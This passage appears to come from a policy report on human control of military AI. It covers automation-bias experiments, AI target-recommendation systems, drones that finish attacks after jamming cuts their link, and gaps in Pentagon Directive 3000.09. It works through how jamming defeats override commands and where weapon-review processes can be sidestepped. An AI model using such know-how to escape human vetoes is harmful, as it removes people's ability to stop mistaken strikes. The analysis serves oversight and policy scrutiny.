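The study offers weaker evidence for why the two groups differed. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI are likely causes, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, so the comparison isn't randomized. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people first used AI during that time. The analysis adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not for every factor that affects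 admission to a military academy.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The trial counts cast doubt on this. The paper describes the analysis as covering cases in which the AI contradicted the person. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so there would be about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Cadets who kept a right answer in those trials didn't reject the AI's advice.

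The same problem would make the rates of automation bias too low, since a machine's recommendation can't lead people to change an answer it already matches. The comparison between the groups probably still holds, because cadets were better at the task and so had more correct answers that they could change to wrong ones, yet they changed fewer.

None of these results transfers directly to weapons. In both the robot experiments and the aircraft surveys, people committed to an answer before they heard the machine's. In a targeting system the recommendation usually comes first, and the person may never form an independent view. The surveys also measured only errors of commission, and Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not detect omissions. Under veto control, the harm comes from an omission, when the person fails to veto.

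The "AI" in these studies was a script or a label, whereas a language model could answer an operator's objections and argue fluently for the wrong target. In the online robot experiment, the two robots that responded aloud to people's choices changed slightly more minds than the silent one. This is only a hint that spoken responses make a machine more persuasive, because the robots used a small set of phrases and gave no real reasons.

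### Remedies

Giving operators more time helps if they can use it to gather new evidence, such as by checking a second camera angle or calling a nearby unit. Participants in the robot experiments could deliberate for as long as they liked, and most still gave way to random advice. Once the image's symbol was gone, another minute would not have helped them. In the aircraft survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with a more obscured picture, so we can't tell how much of the increase was due to time pressure. Cummings and Mitchell let operators negotiate for later arrival times at their targets. When the software also gave explicit recommendations, the operators became preoccupied with perfecting the whole schedule.

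Showing operators how uncertain the machine is may help, if they understand the information. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators without a visual display of uncertainty tended to treat all probabilities alike. The cadets in the survey responded to a sentence about testing, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, and the sentence made people switch more towards bad advice as well as good. A label that overstates a system's reliability could therefore be worse than no label. A reliability label would need to be based on tests in conditions like those the operator faces, and change when those conditions do.

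The cadets' results lend some support to training, as does the nine-country survey, where people who got every practice aircraft right followed AI advice about 18% of the time and those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. But a short introduction to AI might backfire, since people with a moderate background in it switched most often. Practicing the task, with feedback on both the machine's mistakes and their own, seems a better use of soldiers' training time than a lecture on algorithms. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning soldiers to one or the other.

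Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias by Romeo and Conti, which favours designs that make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. The review also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. That is a reason to doubt the checkboxes in Arkin's responsibility advisor, because an operator can tick a box without looking at anything. Requiring operators to write down what the sensors show before they see the machine's answer would make them at least look. The operator's written reason for a decision should cite evidence the machine didn't use, since otherwise people will learn to copy its explanation into the form.

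A second reviewer might help for the same reason, though none of these experiments tested one. In the surveys, cadets switched almost as often for a human adviser (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%), so a reviewer who sees a colleague's decision may simply adopt it. The two reviewers should therefore record their judgements separately before comparing them. Even then, both may be wrong if they rely on the same faulty image.

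Better machines can make the human check less effective. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Suppose an improved system cuts its error rate from 10% to 1%, but its operators come to trust it and catch only 20% of its errors instead of 60%. In 1,000 recommendations, uncaught errors fall from 40 to eight. But the operators now catch only two errors instead of 60, so they can't be relied on as the main safeguard.

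### How long people take to approve a target

Armies now use AI widely to recommend targets, which is different from letting a weapon attack without a human decision. A decision-support system may find a vehicle in drone video, match it with other intelligence and put it on a list. People then decide whether it is a lawful target and whether to strike it, so the weapon may be only semi-autonomous. If the list is long enough, though, they can end up approving targets with little checking.

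Project Maven, the US military's best-known system, began as a way to help tired analysts. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) recalled that when the Pentagon started the project, intelligence analysts were typically spending 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Maven's engineers expected software to sift the video and alert the analysts to what mattered. This is a good use of software because people also miss things after watching for that long.

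Its successor, the Maven Smart System, now speeds up much more of the process. According to Kahn and colleagues, about 20 people using it achieved results comparable to those of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

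These figures describe how fast information moves, not how long anyone spends considering a strike. A commander who receives a file in five minutes instead of five hours could spend the time saved on checking it. Whether that happens depends on how many files arrive:

average time per target = reviewers × hours each works ÷ targets to review

In a hypothetical example, 20 reviewers who each work ten hours a day have 12 minutes for each target if the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, and under two and a half minutes if it proposes 5,000. Retired general Michael Kurilla said, in remarks reported by the Oregon television station KTVZ, that with more data the military needed more people to review and approve all the potential targets. If a force uses AI to cut its staff while lengthening its target list, both changes reduce the time for each decision.

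The most disputed approval times come from Gaza. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) repeats +972 Magazine's April 2024 allegation, based on unnamed sources, that Israel's Lavender system had "pushed aside" the human role in identifying Palestinians as militants. Early reports also suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong. They rely on a later Washington Post investigation to argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

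That explanation shifts the focus from the operator to the commander, who decides what error rate to accept. If the commander accepts a 10% error rate, about 100 people on a list of 1,000 should not be there, and the reviewers have to find them. Giving reviewers an hour per name would help only if they had other evidence and the authority to reject names. Setting the threshold for listing people too low can do as much harm as reviewing them too quickly, and it is harder to notice because each approval follows the rules.

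On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

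Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't use the lack of time as a legal excuse for failing to take precautions. The argument is strong for planned strikes on buildings, where the attacker usually chooses the pace, but weaker for missile defence. Human Rights Watch also argues that decision support can degrade the judgement it is meant to assist. The experiments make that plausible, but the cadets' results suggest that it is not inevitable.

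An essay from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) distinguishes how these systems affect people's responses to recommendations from how they affect the speed and scale of attacks. The effect on speed and scale would remain even if reviewers never made a mistake. If software lets an army find and attack ten times as many lawful targets, and each attack carries the same risk to bystanders, ten times as many bystanders may die even though every approval was correct.

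The share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch is a better measure of whether review works than approval times alone. A practised analyst may correctly reject a bad target in 20 seconds, while a tired one may approve it after 20 minutes. Armies could measure the catch rate in exercises by planting targets known to be wrong, much as airports test their staff by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. With 100 planted errors, they would know the rate to within about ten percentage points. They should plant the errors late in a shift and among many correct recommendations, because reviewers who expect a test every few minutes will be more alert than they would be in a war.

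## Drones that finish the attack after the link is lost

An operator can stop a mistaken attack only if the command reaches the weapon. Most drones receive their commands by radio, and jamming on the front in Ukraine is so heavy that thousands have crashed, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, which cites a Reuters story. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes most unmanned systems as "scrap" once they lose their link. Engineers on both sides have responded with drones that can finish an attack without a link.

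### How jamming defeats an override

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone's receiver can't pick out the operator's signal. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so the closer transmitter has an advantage. If the operator is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 250 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives 1,600 times as strong (assuming similar antennas and nothing in the way).

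CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier report based on dozens of interviews with officials and drone makers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. Drone operators therefore tend to lose control in the last seconds before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones.

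Jamming the command link prevents an attack that still needs the operator's consent, but not one that will proceed unless the operator vetoes it. The operator may still see the attack on video, because a jammer beside the target can drown out commands reaching the drone without disrupting the video signal at a receiver many kilometres away.

Three kinds of weapon handle this differently:

| Weapon | When a person gives permission | Can anyone withdraw it? | After the link fails | Limits on the attack |
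|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with an operator | On approving a target | Yes, by radio | Depends on the model and its settings | Battery or fuel |
| Drone with lock-on | On locking it onto a target | At most while the link works | Continues to the target | Distance it can fly after lock-on |
| Drone that searches alone | Before launch | Not if it has no receiver | Nothing changes | Search area, types of target, battery |

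### Calling off a loitering munition

A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that circles over an area, then dives into a target and explodes. Bode and Watts studied 24 models in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). Most come with the promise that an operator must approve each strike and can call it off by radio if the situation changes. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300B20 Datasheet* (2025) lists a "recommit" function for one of the American munitions that Ukraine has used. An operator who calls off an attack by mistake can try again, and so has less reason to hesitate before calling one off.

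The Switchblade's radio hops between frequencies, which makes it harder to jam, and encrypts its messages, which makes commands harder to forge. Neither feature guarantees that an abort command will arrive.

The battery limits how long any permission can last. According to AeroVironment's *SB400 Datasheet* (2025), the Switchblade 400 can reach an area 20 km away in eight minutes and circle for 27, or reach one 35 km away in 20 minutes and circle for 15. Both add up to about 35 minutes in the air. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600* page lists more than 40 minutes of circling for that larger model.

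Designers have to decide what the munition does if the link fails before then. If it keeps circling, it may regain contact, but it uses up its battery and gives the enemy time to shoot it down. If it returns, it brings a live warhead back towards its own troops. If it self-destructs, it can no longer act on its permission to attack, but the explosion may hurt someone.

A timer helps the munition get through short interruptions. But if it destroys itself after 30 seconds without contact, it could fly more than 900 metres in that time at the Switchblade 400's cruising speed of 113 km/h, so it might lose its link over a field and explode over a village. It therefore also needs a safe place to come down. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, report that crews can program the Israeli Harpy NG to ditch in a chosen area if it can't find its target,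 or to attack a second target instead.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these settings an army uses. Bode and Watts found too little public information to establish how much control operators have in practice, and a munition may have autonomous functions that its users leave switched off. AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today" (quoted in ICRC 2023).

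### Locking on before the link fails

Small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera feed, now often have a module that takes over for the final approach. CSIS describes one of the most widely used, the VGI-9:

1. The pilot enters a PIN to enable the targeting function before the mission, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use it.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how strong the jamming is.
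3. If jamming threatens the link on the way, the pilot switches on "cruise control", which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
4. The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks on.
5. The drone steers itself into the target.

Permission comes at step 4. After that, the only influence CSIS describes is a slight adjustment to the drone's path, while the link lasts, to hit a weaker part of a tank. A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, and the software takes control. These weapons are semi-autonomous because a person has picked the target.

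The following timeline uses CSIS's typical lock-on distance of one kilometre and a jammer that covers the last 250 metres. The drone's speed of 25 metres a second (90 km/h) is invented. The video and control signals add three seconds of delay, and the pilot takes two seconds to react. The drone is assumed to accept a command to break off.

| Time since lock-on | Distance left | Event | Can the pilot stop the attack? |
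|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,000 m | The pilot locks the drone onto a military truck | Yes |
| 25 s | 375 m | A civilian who appears now is the last one the pilot can respond to | Only just |
| 30 s | 250 m | The drone enters the jamming and loses contact | No |
| 34 s | 150 m | A cyclist stops beside the truck | No |
| 40 s | 0 m | The drone hits the truck and explodes | No |

The link is down for ten seconds, but nobody can protect a civilian who arrives in the last 15:

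time without an override = jammed distance ÷ speed + signal delay + reaction time

In 15 seconds a person can walk about 20 metres, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 200. To be sure that nobody would arrive in time to be hurt, the pilot would have to check all of that ground through a camera pointed at the truck before locking on.

ZIR, another Ukrainian module, can operate by itself over a much longer distance, up to 3 km, which would take two minutes at the same speed. If long-range jamming cut the link right after lock-on, a car more than 1.6 km from the target could get there before the drone. On a road where a civilian comes close to the target once every ten minutes on average, the chance of one arriving is about 2% in 15 seconds and 18% in two minutes.

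Artillery crews can't call back a shell either, and it may spend longer in the air. But a shell lands near where its crew aimed, whereas a locked-on drone follows a moving truck, even into a crowded market.

A timer on the lock could reduce this danger. If permission lapsed after 20 seconds without contact, the drone could still cross 250 metres of jamming but would have to abandon a longer chase. It would then need to crash somewhere harmless. Its software might find such a place in open country but probably not in a town.

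### What lock-on has changed

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate from around 10–20% to 70–80%, and that units often need one or two drones for a target instead of eight or nine. These figures are fairly consistent, since a unit needs an average of almost seven drones per hit at a hit rate of 15% and 1.3 at 75%.

These figures may overstate how well the technology works. They come from interviews, some with companies that sell the modules, and a hit means landing within a "reasonable radius", which may damage a tank without destroying it. CSIS also found that highly skilled pilots succeed in 30–50% of missions flown by hand, so lock-on helps them less than it helps beginners.

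Pilots still have good reason to want this guidance. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) describes a pilot with the call sign Mex who struck what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away and said the unit "simply could not hit it" without the extra guidance.

The technology has spread quickly. In 2023 Bode and Watts found references to AI in only two of the 24 loitering munitions they studied, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

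One of the fixed-wing models is the American-made Hornet, which can fly more than 200 km. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used over 10,000 of them in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. (This is a count of launches, not of hits.)

The Hornet is also hard to classify as either a drone that follows a chosen target or one that chooses its own. Janes describes its software as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, while Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says the AI's precise role is very difficult to establish. The same hardware is semi-autonomous if a pilot confirms each truck before the drone attacks, but not if the crew sends it to a road and lets it pick a truck.

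Ukraine's long-range drones have moved in the same direction. In its earlier report, CSIS found that the Lyutyi, which attacks Russian oil refineries, still relied mainly on a person for its final approach. By June 2026, the defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press's *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). But the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify a target.

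### Drones that choose a target alone

Weapons that search for their own targets are older than this war. Israel began work on the original radar-hunting Harpy in the 1980s. The Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours, searching for radar signals on frequencies that its crew set beforehand. Taiwan's similar Chien Hsiang can reportedly break off an attack and go back to circling if the radar switches off, so the enemy's radar crew can stop the attack even if the people who launched the weapon can't.

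The drones in a reported Ukrainian trial had much less specific targets. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy's claim that ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no video feed or other link. "Everything it sees will be killed," he told New Scientist. Smith writes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the drones searched inside a defined area, so anyone who entered it had little protection.

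Crews later flew other drones over the area and reportedly found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. Kokhanovskyy's account is the only public evidence, and his company has an interest in the technology's reputation. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the company has not repeated the trial. Even if the account is accurate, a later inspection can show whom the drones hit, but probably not whether one of the soldiers was trying to surrender.

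UNITED24 Media reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry's rules now forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reported in October 2026 that military officials still said people made the decisions about lethal force. However, a former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Either those tests are exempt from the rules or the rules are less strict than they sound.

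### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had used AI to pick its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise that article, so they don't independently confirm its account.

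Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would look for propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

The evidence that nobody was steering is fairly strong. The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Radio silence alone would be weak evidence, because a drone can receive commands without transmitting, but it needs an antenna to receive them.

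A drone with no operator might be flying to a fixed point on a map, so the software is the more important evidence. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. Ukrainian officials said that the data was not encrypted and that experts found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone was to recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin, but photographs can't show what software it ran.

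The evidence about the fatal flight is weaker. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones that had not exploded, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. That drone never reached the tanks, so its crash doesn't show that it had selected one. A record of what its software detected in the last few seconds could settle the question, but neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions one. The people who examined the code were also on the Ukrainian side of the war. Russia was probably using drones built to choose among targets, but it is less certain that this one had chosen a target when it crashed.

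*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and Meduza both call the drone fully autonomous. Whether that is correct depends on what the operator selected. If the operator chose the propane tanks at that station as a group and the software only had to pick one, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked any propane tank it came across after drifting off course, it was autonomous.

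Experts' statements are also hard to reconcile. *Defining Autonomy*, published before news of the Zaporizhzhia strike, states that no one has fielded complete autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest. It later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

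Better target recognition would probably not have saved the three people, because a person had chosen a petrol station in a city as the target, and a direct hit on the propane tanks could have killed more. An operator watching the video might have noticed people nearby and tried to turn the drone away, but the drone had no antenna and could not have received the command even without jamming.

### Hold fire or carry on

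If every drone held fire when it lost its link, a soldier with a portable jammer could stop any drone attack. Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia and depends heavily on drones, would lose much of its ability to defend itself. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Hoskins goes too far when he also calls human control an illusion because operators defer to the machine. The West Point cadets usually resisted wrong advice, and a pilot who picks a target by eye may have no advice to defer to.

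Drones that abandon the attack can also endanger bystanders, since their explosives come down somewhere. At a hit rate of 15%, a unit loses between five and six drones for every one that hits, compared with one for every three that hit at a rate of 75%. Near a village, drones that finish the attack might therefore endanger fewer bystanders overall.

The opposing argument is that an override that fails under jamming will fail in many of the most important attacks, because armies put jammers around valuable targets. Bode and Watts want states to keep real-time human assessment of each targeting decision. They also call for limits on where and how long such weapons operate, and would keep loitering munitions that work autonomously out of populated areas.

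This argument is much stronger against drones that choose their own targets than against lock-on. A pilot who locks onto a tank on an empty road has approved that attack less than a minute before impact, and losing the link removes only the chance to change the decision. It seems reasonable for the drone to continue through ten seconds of jamming in that case, and the Pentagon's rule would allow it, since a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact may still engage a target a person has already selected. The case for continuing is even stronger for interceptors that chase other drones, because their targets have nobody aboard. If the target is a van in a busy town, the pilot should not attack without keeping the ability to call it off.

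When a drone searches for targets alone, no person has considered the particular target, so only the limits set before launch constrain the attack. Those limits might be enough for a search confined to enemy warships far out at sea, but not in a city, where a drone may correctly recognise a propane tank and have no way to tell who is standing beside it.

Both armies also fly drones that avoid the dilemma by trailing a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming can't affect the cable, so the pilot can steer away until almost the last moment. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but a commander could still use these drones near civilians and save the self-steering ones for open ground.

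## The Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09

For US forces, written policy partly determines whether a drone may finish an attack after losing its link. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out what autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to do during an attack, and which of them need senior officials' approval before development or fielding. It does not apply to mines, although many fit its definition of an autonomous weapon, or to munitions that an operator guides by wire, which presumably include drones steered through a fibre-optic cable.

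### The version in force

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. That summer the Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. A revised text took effect on 25 January 2023.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September, 90 days later, and to review it every year after that. No new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

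The memorandum leaves unclear what an update would change. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that the AI they adopt is controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A drone without a radio receiver would be hard to reconcile with that definition.

### What counts as appropriate judgement

The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't specify a level. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 paper in which the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to control it manually.

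A commander who approves each tank on a screen before a drone attacks it could meet the directive's standard. So could a commander who studies a stretch of empty desert for an hour, then sends a drone to attack any tank it finds there in the next 20 minutes. In a town, that hour of study would be much less useful, because people and vehicles would move. The directive has no test for when judgement becomes too remote from the attack, so officials must decide case by case.

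The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. A ship's Phalanx gun, for example, fires without human approval when in automatic mode. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. A Pentagon official nonetheless told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

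### Limits of time and area

A weapon has to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, and within any other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. As a rule for the weapon's software, this becomes:

continue = (within time AND within area AND within other limits) OR new operator input

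This resembles a permission that expires, but the directive lets the commander set the limits and specifies no maximum time or area. If a commander intends a drone to search 400 square kilometres for three days, the drone can do so and still comply with the rule.

Unlike Arkin's governor, the directive also doesn't make holding fire the general default. It lists jamming, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But it defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives, and says this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never engaging. That standard suits a ship's defences better than a drone that hunts trucks, and it gives wide discretion to whoever decides what is acceptable.

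### When the link fails

Under the 2012 version, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text has no separate clause on lost communications, but its definitions and limits lead to much the same result.

| Situation when the link fails | Semi-autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
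|---|---|---|
| No operator has selected a target | May not attack | May select a target and attack within its limits |
| An operator has selected a target | May continue to that target | May continue |
| The weapon can't stay within its time or area limits | Must stop, because it can't ask | Must stop, because it can't ask |

The drone that is jammed for ten seconds after locking onto a truck is in the second row. It may continue because the directive does not require a working link after the operator has selected the target.

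The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. This includes missiles that switch on their seekers after launch, but crews must follow procedures that maximise the probability that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. Because the definition depends on intention, a missile fired at warships is still semi-autonomous if it hits a fishing boat that has drifted among them.

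An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes how this could go wrong. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one.

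The article treats the exclusion of very broad targets as only implied, but the glossary states that neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank is a specific target group. In the example, a tank moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 13 km after 20 minutes, a circle of more than 550 square kilometres. A drone that attacks any tank of the right model in that circle is attacking a type of target rather than a specific group. Unless sensors have followed each tank since the commander's decision, the sensible reading is that the original permission has lapsed and an operator must select the targets again.

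### Controls and testing

The directive requires screens and controls that trained operators can readily understand. These must show the weapon's status, which actions the operator has to perform, and which the system will perform by itself. The directive also requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. If Patriot's displays had met this standard in 2003, the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" might have known that the order would release missiles.

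The directive requires "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons to let an operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but it doesn't specify how much time the operator should have. Other autonomous weapons don't have to give an operator a veto over each attack, but the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principles don't specify whether a person has to do this or whether it must work under jamming. A drone without a receiver could comply only by shutting itself down, which would require it to detect its own unintended behavior.

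Testing has to be realistic and include adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers also look for unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must check that any later change has not weakened the system's critical safety features. If an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, they must also show before it enters service that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

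The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it doesn't specify how many errors a weapon can make and still pass. It calls for more assurance where a wrong engagement would do more harm, so a weapon that might hit an airliner should face stricter tests than one that might hit an empty truck.

### The senior review

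An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must both approve it each time. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding.

In the first round, these officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps the weapon within its limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. In the second round, they verify that tests have demonstrated the weapon's performance under realistic conditions and that training and controls are adequate.

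This is stricter than Arkin's two keys, because three people must agree and the operator's immediate superior can't be one of them. But the three approve a type of weapon and its intended uses, and nobody in the review considers a particular attack.

Four categories are exempt from the senior review, though not from the rules on judgement, limits and testing:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
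- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against urgent or mass attacks. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against materiel.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jammers.

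The exemption for defending bases and crewed ships makes sense, given the speed of incoming missiles. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify, since it does not require the attack to be urgent or large-scale. A supervised gun on an uncrewed boat could qualify, even though it would be protecting only equipment and the approaching boat might have a crew.

### Two weapons on the flow chart

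The directive includes a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs the senior review. They could apply it to two hypothetical weapons. The first is an automatic gun that protects an air base from drone swarms while an operator watches, ready to stop it. The second is a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for enemy tanks and attacks any it recognises.

| Question | Base-defence gun | Tank-hunting drone |
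|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use? | No | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends people's bases or crewed platforms from urgent or mass attacks by materiel? | Yes | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles from materiel? | Not needed | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? | Not needed | No |
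| Result | Ordinary purchasing rules | Senior review |

Small changes can alter these results. If engineers add a mode for shooting at people who climb the fence, the gun needs the senior review, because people are not materiel. A truck speeding towards the gate is a harder case, because the truck is materiel but has a driver. Canning's rule about targeting machines has the same difficulty with occupied vehicles.

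The tank-hunting drone could avoid the review, even if it carried the same sensors and software, if its developers intended it to attack only after an operator had selected each tank. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones similarly. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. The directive requires a review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but it is unclear how this applies to an ability that the software has but nobody officially intends to use.

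Commanders in the field must get approval before changing how they use an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. For a drone like this, an order may be the only thing preventing a change from semi-autonomous to autonomous use. A software lock that only the approving officials could open would be a stronger safeguard and would leave a record.

The directive also relies on the armed services to submit their own weapons for review. The services must document why a weapon is exempt and can ask a working group for advice, but the directive describes no independent check of their decision. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. If a developer updates the targeting software every two weeks, each update may look minor compared with the one before, so someone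 has to keep comparing the latest version with the approved one.

### Waivers and the public record

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive doesn't define urgency or put a time limit on the waiver. The general duties to test the weapon and obey the law remain, but the reviewing officials no longer have to verify that anyone has met them.

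The Pentagon could improve this by having each waiver of a weapon's review expire after, say, 90 days unless the deputy secretary renewed it. The directive already expects a weapon to stop or get further operator input when it exceeds its limits, and the same principle would work for waivers.

Little is known about how often officials have used the senior review process. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert said "We have started that process" but would not give details because the matter was classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department has since declined to discuss particular weapons.

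The 2019 answer could mean that the services did not want any weapon that needed the review, that they kept their designs semi-autonomous to avoid it, or that they classified some weapons as exempt when they were not. If the review discouraged risky designs, it worked even though no one used it, but the services would also have left it unused if it was easy to avoid.

According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that US forces are not currently authorised to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The text doesn't establish that, since it provides for both approval and a waiver. Only a record of the decisions could show whether any weapon has received either.

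### What Congress has done

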